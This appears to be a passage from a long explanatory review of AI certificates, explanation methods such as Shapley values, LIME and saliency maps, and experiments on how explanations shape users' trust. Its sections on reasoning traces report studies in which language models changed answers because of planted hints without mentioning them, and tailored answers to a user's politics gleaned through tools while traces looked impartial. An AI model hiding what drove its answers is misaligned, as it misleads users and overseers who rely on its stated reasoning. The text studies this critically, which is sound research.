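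A longer explanation might narrow the gap but would lose the quickness that makes labels useful. Tausch and colleagues also suggest directing formal verification at professional buyers, such as the staff who choose software for a bank. These buyers have the time to read a certificate's conditions and the authority to reject the product, and their customers would benefit without having to interpret a seal. The experiments with ordinary users cannot show whether professionals would respond to better evidence.

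### When users see the system perform

After participants had invested, Tausch and colleagues told half of them that five years had passed and the advisor had earned 10% a year, and told the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Both groups also read that market conditions had contributed to the result. Trust was still 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, and participants rated the advisor's dependability 4.91 out of 7 on average after a gain, compared with 3.42 after a loss. No label in the experiment had an effect nearly as large.

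Tausch and colleagues consider this a problem because one investment result reflects luck as well as the advisor's quality, whereas a proof concerns only the advisor. They are right about the luck, but participants had reason to give the result more weight, since investors care about returns and the proof did not guarantee any. The participants' mistake was drawing such a strong conclusion from a single period. Tausch and colleagues suggest showing customers how other investments did over the same time, which would help them tell a bad advisor from a bad market.

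They had also predicted a backlash, in which trust would fall further after a loss if the advisor had come with a certificate or proof. The evidence for this was weak. Trust fell by slightly different amounts in the four groups, but no two groups differed reliably, and the largest drop seemed to be for the human advisor. The lack of a clear backlash is not very surprising, because the labels had not raised users' trust or expectations of FinBot before the loss.

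One experiment did find a backlash where a certificate had raised expectations. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises the experiment, which has the same name and was presented at a 2026 conference on human-computer interaction. Participants used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, those with a certified system trusted it more and were less vigilant. Once they had used it, their trust depended mainly on its reliability, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect. But a certified system that performed badly fell further short of users' expectations than an uncertified one did, and this disappointment lowered their trust.

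The certificate's one apparently useful effect on behaviour was to increase relative AI reliance among people with an unreliable system, who more often gave up a wrong answer for the AI's right one. This would be a clear benefit only if they also kept their own right answers just as often.

Despite these results, certificates can still matter to experienced users, because experience reveals some failures much better than others. The network in the earlier example raised 192 false alarms and missed two of 40 cancers. A dermatologist who used it would discover the false alarms, because she examines those lesions or sends them for biopsy. She might never hear about the two missed cancers, or might hear only months later, when the patients return. She would therefore learn from experience to doubt the network's warnings, even though false alarms are errors on the safe side. To learn how often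 it misses a cancer, she needs someone to have followed up the lesions it cleared. A certificate could provide this information if its issuer had required such a test and printed the result.

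## What an explanation of a network's output tells the user

Unlike a certificate, which applies to a whole system, an explanation concerns one output, so it could reveal that the network produced that output for a bad reason. Whether it does depends on the kind of explanation and whether it describes what the network actually did.

### Five kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank's network scores loan applications out of 100, and the bank refuses any that score below 45. A refused applicant might see any of these:

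| Kind of explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| Weights on input features | "Missed payment: −30 points. Low income: −20 points." |
| Similar past cases | "Of the five past applicants most like you, four did not repay." |
| Smallest change that would alter the output | "Without the missed payment, you would have got the loan." |
| Written justification | "Your income is low for a loan of this size, and you recently missed a payment." |
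| Reasoning trace | Several paragraphs in which a language model works through the application before it decides |

Engineers can produce the first three for almost any network by running it or examining its data. The last two are text from a language model. The model writes a justification after its answer, too late to affect the decision. It writes a reasoning trace before the answer, so the trace can affect the decision, but it may omit other things that affected it.

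### Dividing a score between two features

A bank's network gives a score of 20 to an applicant with a low income and a missed payment, and 70 to an ordinary applicant with neither problem. The bank can find out how much each problem contributed to the 50-point difference by running the network with neither problem, each one alone, and both.

| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
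| **Ordinary income** | 70 | 50 |
| **Low income** | 60 | 20 |

The contribution of low income depends on when it enters the calculation. It lowers the score by 10 points if the payment record is clean and by 30 if it isn't. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1951 to divide a group's gains among its members, resolve this by averaging the contribution over every order in which the features could change.

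| Order | Low income | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Income changes first | −10 | −40 |
| Payment record changes first | −30 | −20 |
| **Average** | **−20** | **−30** |

The two averages add up to the full difference of −50. Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that Shapley values are the only additive way to assign contributions to features that has this property and certain other desirable ones.

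Uniqueness does not determine which comparison to use, however. If the bank compares the applicant with someone who has an ordinary income but has also missed a payment, the difference is only 30 points, all of it due to low income. The missed payment's contribution drops from the largest to zero, although the network and the applicant are the same. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes several choices like this that lead to different values for the same decision, including different ways to "turn off" a feature.

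The applicant also can't work out from the weights what to do. The weights suggest that the missed payment matters more, but correcting either problem would raise the score enough to get the loan, to 60 or 50. An applicant who wants to reapply would learn more from knowing the smallest change that would get the loan.

Twenty features give more than a million combinations to score. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, and that Lundberg and Lee's SHAP method approximates them by assuming that features are independent and the model is linear. Income and missed payments are unlikely to be independent, so the approximation can add an error that the applicant cannot see.

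### A simple model around one case

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, takes another route to feature weights. It fits a simple model that imitates the network only for inputs close to the one in question. For a photograph, it works as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies, grey out a random selection of patches in each, and run the network on every copy.
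3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. Fit a formula that predicts the network's output from the patches that are present, using only a few patches.

The fit minimises the sum, over all copies, of

similarity to the original × (network's output − formula's output)²

Suppose a network gives a photograph a 90% probability of showing a wolf. Hiding the snow in the background lowers the probability to 20%, while hiding only the animal's face lowers it to 85%. The formula 0.15 + 0.70 × snow + 0.05 × face fits all three results, where snow and face are each 1 if that patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden. LIME would highlight the snow because it has the larger weight.

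The formula imitates the network poorly if the network's behaviour is highly nonlinear even among similar inputs, because no sum of separate contributions will match it. Patches may also be unable to express the reason for a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", which no single patch can explain. But when they tested LIME on simple classifiers that used at most ten known features per prediction, it recovered more than 90% of those features on average.

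LIME can expose faults that an accuracy figure hides. One classifier sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was right only 57% of the time on websites about the same two subjects.

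### The wolf and the husky

The best-known argument for basing trust on explanations comes from the same paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

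They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right, but the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing which parts of each photograph had determined the prediction.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
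|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

In this case, an explanation reduced misplaced trust. But the students saw no good classifier, so we can't tell from the experiment whether explanations help people distinguish good classifiers from bad ones or just make them more suspicious. The students also knew that classifiers can rely on backgrounds, which most users don't know. Later experiments with ordinary users have had much more mixed results.

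The example also depends on the highlighted snow being the real cause of the classifier's output. Ribeiro and colleagues knew that it was because they had built the fault into the classifier, but users of other networks don't have that assurance.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. People easily confuse the two, but an explanation can have either without the other.

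Suppose the dermatologist's network has learned to associate melanoma with the small rulers that doctors place beside suspicious moles. A picture that highlights the ruler would seem absurd to her, but it would be faithful, and she could see from it that she shouldn't rely on the output. If it instead highlighted the mole's irregular edge, it would seem medically sound and mislead her. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, particularly where explanations have legal consequences.

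Researchers can produce such explanations without meaning to. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often score explanations by how closely the highlighted words match the words people would highlight. By that measure, an explanation that points to the irregular edge scores higher than one that points to the ruler. The problem is greater with language models. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), the way developers train these models makes their explanations of themselves "plausible by default".

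Nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because that would require already knowing the network's reasoning. Researchers use indirect tests instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls validating these tests an open problem because they rely on different assumptions and can disagree.

### Scrambling the network

One such test checks whether an explanation changes when the network does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied it to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the network's output. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a faithful map should change completely.

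Some maps did change, including the simplest kind, which shows how much a small change in each pixel would alter the output. But maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a photograph without using a network. The method could seem convincing because an outline of a bird looks like a good reason to answer "bird".

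Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels and could only guess on new images, yet several methods still produced maps in which the object stood out. Someone looking at such a map could mistake it for evidence that the network had learned to recognise the object.

A method that fails the test in one setting may pass it in another. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version, because its maps highlighted the right object for a trained network and looked different for a random one. When an image has only one object to highlight, good and bad maps may look alike. Passing the test is only weak evidence that a map is accurate, since a map can depend on the network's weights and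 still misrepresent what they do.

### Planting a hint

To test whether a reasoning trace is faithful, researchers ask a language model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts their finding that text favouring a particular answer could significantly shift a model's answers while its written reasoning never mentioned that text. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained specifically to write long reasoning traces. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

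Young tested 12 models, some newer and some older, on 498 questions with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. A written hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the trace contained an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A second scoring method gave an overall rate of 82.6% on the same traces. The percentages therefore depend heavily on the test, and comparisons within one experiment are more informative than comparisons between experiments.

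In Young's experiment, the type of hint made a large difference. Of the influential hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 79.4% were acknowledged in the traces, compared with 53.9% of those that cited a professor and 35.5% of those that told the model it had given this answer before. People often tell a chatbot what they or an expert believe, but they seldom give it a stolen answer key.

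Many users also never see the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which hints had changed the answers of 12 models. In 55.4% of these cases, the trace acknowledged the hint but the final answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did. A user who read only the answers would have learned of the hint in about a third of cases.

### Hints that arrive through a tool

The newest test is closer to how people now use language models, which can search a mailbox or read files before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions people disagree about, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The models also received information about the user's views, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails, and either in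 the user's message or as the result of a tool. The researchers then checked whether, when an answer matched the user's views, the model's trace recorded a decision to tailor it.

In all 15 models, traces recorded this decision less often when the model had to infer the views from raw material. They also recorded it less often when the views came through a tool than when they came in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points depending on the model. An assistant that has read someone's email may therefore give an answer that suits their politics, with a trace that looks like impartial analysis.

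Gema and colleagues instructed the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information. This narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four, where the gap is the difference between how often reasoning traces left out tailoring to views from a tool and to views in the user's message. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the traces left out more of the tailoring to views in the message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help.

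All these tests rely on material that researchers planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for illogical shortcuts without planting anything, and confirmed them in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces for 13 questions. In a separate conversation, the same model flagged a clearly illogical step in all 13, which the paper takes as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But this is weak evidence, because the model also flagged steps in 40 other questions.

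### Is a missing hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests classify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network performs a vast number of operations, so any readable account has to leave most of them out. A trace could omit the hint and still describe reasoning that the model used.

They applied two other tests to traces that had failed a hint test. In one, they replaced the trace with three dots to see whether the answer changed, which would show that the model had depended on the trace. In the other, they altered the model's weights so that it "unlearned" a single step of the reasoning, then checked again whether the answer changed. For some models, more than half of the traces that had failed the hint test passed another test. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) offers a possible reason for such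 variation. When errors were inserted into traces in its experiments, the effect on the rest of the model's output depended on the difficulty of the task.

Zaman and Srivastava also had models answer each question many times. In nearly 90% of cases, one small model mentioned the professor hint in at least one of 16 traces. Extra attempts made little difference when the hints were data tags or visual markers.

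The objection is right about the word "unfaithful", and it shows that a failed hint test doesn't mean the rest of the trace is made up. It is less reassuring for users, who usually read one trace rather than 16. If that trace doesn't mention the professor, the user won't know that the answer might have been different without her, even if the other steps are accurate.

### What an unfaithful explanation is still good for

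An explanation can help a user check an answer even if it has nothing to do with how the network found that answer. For example, a mathematician can judge whether each step of a proof sketch follows without knowing how the sketch was produced.

An explanation helps only to the extent that the user can check its steps. A dermatologist who reads "irregular edge" can look at the mole again and may notice something she had missed. She still doesn't know whether the network used the edge, so the explanation gives her no reason to expect sound reasoning about the next patient. Intrinsic trust, which comes from seeing that a system reasons well, requires an explanation that accurately describes how the system reached its output. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) found that summaries of reasoning traces raised people's trust without improving their performance. They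 recommend treating traces as part of the interface rather than as accounts of how the model works.

The refused loan applicant is in a weaker position than either. He has no independent answer to check the score against, because the score is the decision. If the bank's explanation cites his missed payment but the network actually relied on his postcode, he may spend a year repairing his payment record and be refused again. He also won't know that he has grounds for a complaint.

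### Testing an explanation by changing the input

A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the network will do with a different input. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used AI agents to find odd behaviour in language models and test whether explanations of it helped with such predictions. In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a short program that picks random numbers. In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the range of one command as 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. The program's two settings were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake occurred once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused it.

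This kind of explanation identifies what in the input caused the output, but not the calculation in between. That is enough for many purposes. A full investigation costs only one or two dollars, so a bank could afford one for every disputed refusal.

Asking the model itself is less reliable. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own behaviour, and trained each on the same information about the other. Neither predicted itself better than the other model did. At least in this experiment, the models had no special insight into their own behaviour.

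### Reading the network's internals

Some researchers study a model's activations, the numbers its neurons produce as it processes an input, hoping to avoid relying on the model's own explanation. The output is calculated from these numbers, so an accurate reading of them would be faithful to how the model produced it, which no written justification can guarantee. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into a limited number of active features, which researchers label with concepts. Other tools use networks to describe activations in plain language or answer questions about them.

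These tools have helped investigators uncover quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into models, such as a secret word. Karvonen and colleagues tested three of them on natural behaviour. They showed an AI agent a conversation and asked it to predict, with or without a tool, whether a particular change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions.

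A secret word is easy to spot because it is active inside the model but appears nowhere in the conversation. With natural behaviour, the cause is usually visible, but it is hard to tell which of many visible details mattered. The tools generally picked up both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. When a change did alter the behaviour, one tool's descriptions included the causal link only 0.6% of the time. A plain-language description of activations can also mislead, because it is the output of another trained network and its faithfulness is also in question.

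The agent could only read activations. Changing activations and observing the effect on the output gives stronger evidence of cause, but Karvonen and colleagues excluded this method because it comes close to running the experiment the agent had to predict. They leave open whether the missing connections are in the network's weights, which these tools do not read, or in the activations, where better tools might find them.

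## What explanations do to users' trust and reliance

Banks, hospitals and software companies that attach explanations to a network's outputs usually hope that people will accept the right outputs and reject the wrong ones. But explanations can also be persuasive, and if they are only persuasive, people will accept more wrong outputs as well as more right ones.

Schoeffer and colleagues point out that accuracy can improve simply because people follow more advice, so researchers have to count acceptance separately for right and wrong outputs to tell whether explanations improve people's judgement. Suppose an AI is right in 75 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and explanations raise people's acceptance of its answers by eight percentage points, whether the answers are right or wrong. People gain six right decisions and lose two, so their accuracy rises by four points although their judgement is no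 better. If the AI were right in only 40 of the 100 cases, the same change would lower their accuracy by 1.6 points.

### From placebo explanations to language models

An explanation may be persuasive even if it has no content. In 2019 Eiband and colleagues tested placebo explanations, which have the form of a reason but contain nothing that would help users judge the output. An example would be "The system chose this option after analysing your data." Fernandes and colleagues cite that work as evidence that the mere presence of an explanation can affect trust.

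Explanations with real content also persuaded people in Bansal and colleagues' law school admission experiment. People who saw them accepted more of the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites two meta-analyses that are also discouraging. One found that an AI's advice improved people's performance but that adding explanations didn't improve it further. The other, covering 106 experiments, found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The paper also cites a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see how a model arrived at its prediction were sometimes less likely to notice a large error, apparently because they studied the model's reasoning instead of the case.

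Language models have made the question more pressing, because they write fluent reasons for almost every answer without anyone asking for them.

### Acceptance of right and wrong answers

Four recent experiments counted separately how often people accepted right and wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An invented assistant called Theta answered every question, about half of them correctly. Its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, with links to three sources, with both or with neither. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, including those for wrong answers, after the researchers told it which answer to defend.

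In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether each car's asking price was reasonable, with advice from an AI that was correct for 75% of the cars. Some participants saw a written explanation, and some saw two extra verdicts from the AI, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the car's specifications.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people claims from fact-checking websites. An AI labelled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage, and half of its labels were wrong. Participants decided whether to use the label or do more research. One group read an explanation of the label, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third read neither. Everyone could open the two documents on which the AI had based its label. *Show me the evidence* reports a positive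 correlation between trust and reliance, but this result should be treated with caution because the paper also reports negative correlations within all three groups. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints the experiment, so the two do not count as separate evidence.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied what happens when people cannot check an answer themselves. They showed 125 high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for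 and against the answer.

| Experiment | What was added to the bare answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% |
| Kim and colleagues | Sources | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Explanation | 70% → 75% | 60% → 62% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Separate verdicts from photographs and specifications | 70% → 75% | 58% → 64% |
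| Warren and colleagues | Explanation of the label | 73% → 76% | 36% → 39% |
| Warren and colleagues | Explanation of the uncertainty | 73% → 71% | 36% → 32% |
| Palod and colleagues | Argument for the answer | 60% → 74% | 54% → 58% |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 60% → 68% | 54% → 47% |
| Palod and colleagues | Summary of the trace | 60% → 66% | 54% → 51% |
| Palod and colleagues | Full trace | 60% → 75% | 54% → 54% |

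In all four experiments, people who saw an explanation supporting the answer accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. Some of these increases are small enough to be due to chance, including both increases for Warren and colleagues' explanation of the label and the two-point rise in acceptance of wrong advice about cars. But none of the experiments suggests that a one-sided explanation helps people reject wrong answers.

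Explanations may persuade people more when the answer is right. In three of the experiments, acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones, but neither Kim and colleagues nor the study of car prices found a reliable difference between the two increases. Kim and colleagues' participants also had less room to accept more wrong answers, because they already agreed with 78% of them. The figure was high because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

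The benefits to accuracy were modest. Averaged over Theta's right and wrong answers, Kim and colleagues' participants were correct 44.5% of the time with a bare answer, 47.7% with an explanation and 52.6% with sources alone. They would have scored 50% by accepting every answer. In the study of car prices, participants who saw both the explanations and the separate verdicts were right 66.9% of the time, but would have reached 75% by always following the AI.

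### Why explanations make wrong answers more convincing

An explanation can seem to justify a wrong answer as well as a right one. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how well each response justified its answer, on a seven-point scale. When responses included an explanation but no sources, the average rating was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. When the response was wrong, participants were also more confident in their own final answers if it included an explanation (5.47, compared with 4.92 without one).

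Part of the effect may come from participants distrusting unexplained answers. Twenty-eight participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. Each person saw some answers with explanations and some without, so the unexplained ones may have seemed worse than they would have on their own.

People can also trust a model's advice too much when its separate verdicts agree. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI's verdicts from a car's photographs and from its specifications sometimes matched and sometimes conflicted. When they matched, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and acceptance of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. When they conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. Participants seem to have taken a match as evidence that the advice was right, but the researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was right equally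 often whether the verdicts matched or conflicted. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could share the same mistake.

An explanation may also affect how much responsibility users assign to the AI. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people whether used cars were worth more or less than $15,000. All of them received an AI's advice, and 102 also saw SHAP weights for features of the car. The weights made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent were, other things being equal, less likely to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But they also tended to think the AI more competent and to hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more of these mistakes.

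These opposite effects can partly cancel out, which may help explain why experiments on explanations often find little overall effect. The evidence for each step is weaker than the evidence that the weights changed how transparent the AI seemed. Matschak and colleagues assigned the explanations at random, but they measured trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task. People who had often followed the AI might have made sense of their choices afterwards by rating it as competent and responsible.

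### Reasoning traces and their summaries

Fernandes and colleagues found that summaries of reasoning traces raise trust without improving performance. In their experiment, 559 people each solved ten logic problems of the kind used in law school admission tests, with help from a chatbot. The researchers had selected problems on which both of the models they used gave the same answers, five right and five wrong.

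| | Answer only | Summary of trace | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 189 | 183 |
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems participants thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The comparison between summaries and bare answers is fair because both groups used GPT-5. The lower score with full traces is harder to interpret because that group used a different model and had to press a button to see its final answer after the trace appeared. Participants could also ask follow-up questions, which one model may have answered better than the other. The trace itself may have lowered the score, but this experiment cannot separate its effect from the effects of these other differences.

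Participants' own accounts suggest how a trace could do harm. In the full-trace group, 35% described accepting the model's answers with little evaluation, compared with 28% in the summary group. Only 21% of the full-trace group worked out an answer first and then compared it with the model's, versus 29% of the summary group. Another 10% of the full-trace group, including one participant who asked the model to "dumb it down", found the text a burden.

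Palod and colleagues found a better result for full traces. People who saw them judged 60.4% of answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer. Participants judged answers instead of solving problems with a chatbot, and each group had only 25 people, so the effect of full traces on judgement remains unsettled.

Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards and which described nothing DeepSeek R1 had done, but for only 56.5% of the actual traces. Their feeling of understanding was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not, yet they correctly judged whether the answer was right less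 often when they found the trace helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%).

### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod and colleagues found that arguments on both sides helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but their figures do not support their conclusion that no other kind of explanation really did. Summaries of the trace also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, though by less. Full traces produced the same overall accuracy as arguments on both sides.

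The experiment is also too small to rank the explanations. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance alone would typically make the acceptance rates of two equally skilled groups differ by about seven percentage points. The difference between people who saw arguments on both sides and people who saw only the answer was roughly that size.

The idea is still worth pursuing, because readers given a one-sided argument have to think of the objections themselves, which is hard for people who cannot solve the problem. A list of objections can help them judge the answer, provided that the objections to wrong answers are stronger than those to right ones. In an example from the study, DeepSeek R1 had correctly evaluated an integral. The argument against its answer listed mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but did not identify any in the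 solution. An attentive reader could take that as a sign that the answer was right, but another might notice only that there were arguments on both sides and lose confidence in it.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

Fok and Weld argue that explanations rarely help because few let the user verify the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who ran experiments with mazes, add that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against what they expect to gain from it.

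An explanation can make an AI's answer easy to check. For example, someone solving a large maze may try many dead ends, but if an AI draws its route on the maze, she only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

A forecast, by contrast, can't be verified from its explanation. Suppose an AI predicts that a student will drop out of university next year and shows the weights behind its prediction, such as 30 points for absences and 15 for low grades. The weights may accurately describe the AI's calculation, but they can't confirm that the student will drop out. To judge the forecast, the user has to make her own, which is the work the AI was supposed to do for her.

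A calculation shows why the cost of checking matters. Suppose a wrong route through a maze costs the user €10, the AI is right 70% of the time, and solving a maze takes effort that she values at €5. Her average costs are then:

- **Accept every route without checking:** 0.3 × €10 = €3
- **Solve every maze herself:** €5
- **Check every drawn route, at €0.50 each, and solve the maze if the route is wrong:** €0.50 + 0.3 × €5 = €2

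She does best to check the answers when the route is drawn, but without it she does best to accept them all, including the wrong ones. If the explanation were so long that checking it took €2 worth of effort, the total would be €3.50 and she would again be better off accepting everything. Over-reliance can therefore be a sensible response to the effort of checking, and an explanation reduces over-reliance only by making checking easy enough.

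Several of the recent findings fit this account. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then said that Brazil had about 213 million of South America's roughly 430 million people, or about half. A reader can spot this contradiction from the explanation alone. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% of the time when it did not. But the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. People also usually accepted an answer even when its own explanation refuted it, so an easy check doesn't help readers who don't make it.

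Sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers too, although participants opened them only about a quarter of the time and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly in 37.0% of cases, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them. This difference overstates the effect of opening a source if careful people open more of them. In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud. When ChatGPT calculated how many grains of rice go on the last square of a Go board if the number doubles on each square, it used the wrong board size. One participant accepted the answer at first, then checked a source and corrected it.

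People check more when the evidence is easier to reach. Warren and colleagues put their documents in the same window as the AI's label, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Three of the 208 participants never opened a document. The comparison with Kim and colleagues' links is loose, because Warren and colleagues' participants had to decide whether the AI's label was good enough to release and could ask for more research instead.

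Their experiment also shows that explanations can replace checking. Of the people who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. This difference did not measurably change how often people used right or wrong labels, perhaps because those who saw an explanation went back to the documents when it seemed weak. People who read an explanation instead of the evidence may do worse when the evidence is harder to reach.

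The clearest positive result comes from *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026). A chatbot made claims about a dataset, and citations let readers see the analysis steps behind each claim and the results of those steps. People who had citations judged correct claims to be more accurate, and wrong claims less accurate, than people who had no explanation. For wrong claims, citations also worked better than showing the program code, presumably because the steps were easier to read. Designers of explanations hope for this pattern, but the experiments measured how accurate the claims seemed, not what people would have done with them.

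### Results that fit the account less well

Some explanations appear to help people even though they do not let anyone verify the answer. In Schemmer and colleagues' study of detecting fake hotel reviews, seeing which words had influenced the AI may have helped people follow its good advice without making them more likely to follow its bad advice. Highlighted words cannot prove that a review is fake, but they may draw attention to clues that people had missed.

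Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants were unlikely to be able to solve, yet every group that saw some kind of explanation judged more answers correctly than the group that saw none. People who cannot solve a problem may still recognise a doubtful step in someone else's solution. The cost-of-checking account allows for this, since following a solution is usually easier than finding one. If they can, explanations can help beyond tasks like mazes, where anyone can check the whole answer.

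An explanation can also be easy to read without changing how much users rely on the AI. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants reviewed an AI's suggestions for a hospital's shift plan while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They welcomed the explanations and spent more time looking at them, but the number of suggestions they accepted and their confidence did not change significantly. They also spent less time looking at the shift plan itself, which they needed to check to tell whether a suggestion was good.

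### What the experiments leave untested

The participants were mainly novices with little to lose, as in most research on reliance. Kim and colleagues paid everyone a flat $3.75, and Palod and colleagues' participants could earn at most $2 from good judgements. If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, those with more at stake should check more. A dermatologist who could harm a patient might use an explanation more carefully than someone guessing about the population of Brazil. Her knowledge of the subject also makes some checks easier, but she may have only a few minutes for each patient.

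The AI was also wrong unusually often. Half of its answers were wrong in three of the four experiments in the first table, and a quarter were wrong in the other. Researchers need plenty of wrong answers to measure how people respond to them, but the error rate also affects whether checking is worthwhile. If the AI in the maze example were right 95% of the time, accepting every route would cost an average of €0.50, while checking every route would cost €0.75, so a sensible user would stop checking, even with the route drawn for her. As AI systems improve, explanations may therefore help users catch fewer of the remaining errors, unless those errors are serious or checking takes almost no effort.

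Participants in the studies by Kim and colleagues and by Matschak and colleagues, and in the study of car prices, got no feedback on whether their decisions were right. Someone who uses the same assistant for months might learn that its explanations sound just as good when it is wrong, or which parts are worth checking. These experiments, most of which took less than an hour, cannot show whether that happens.

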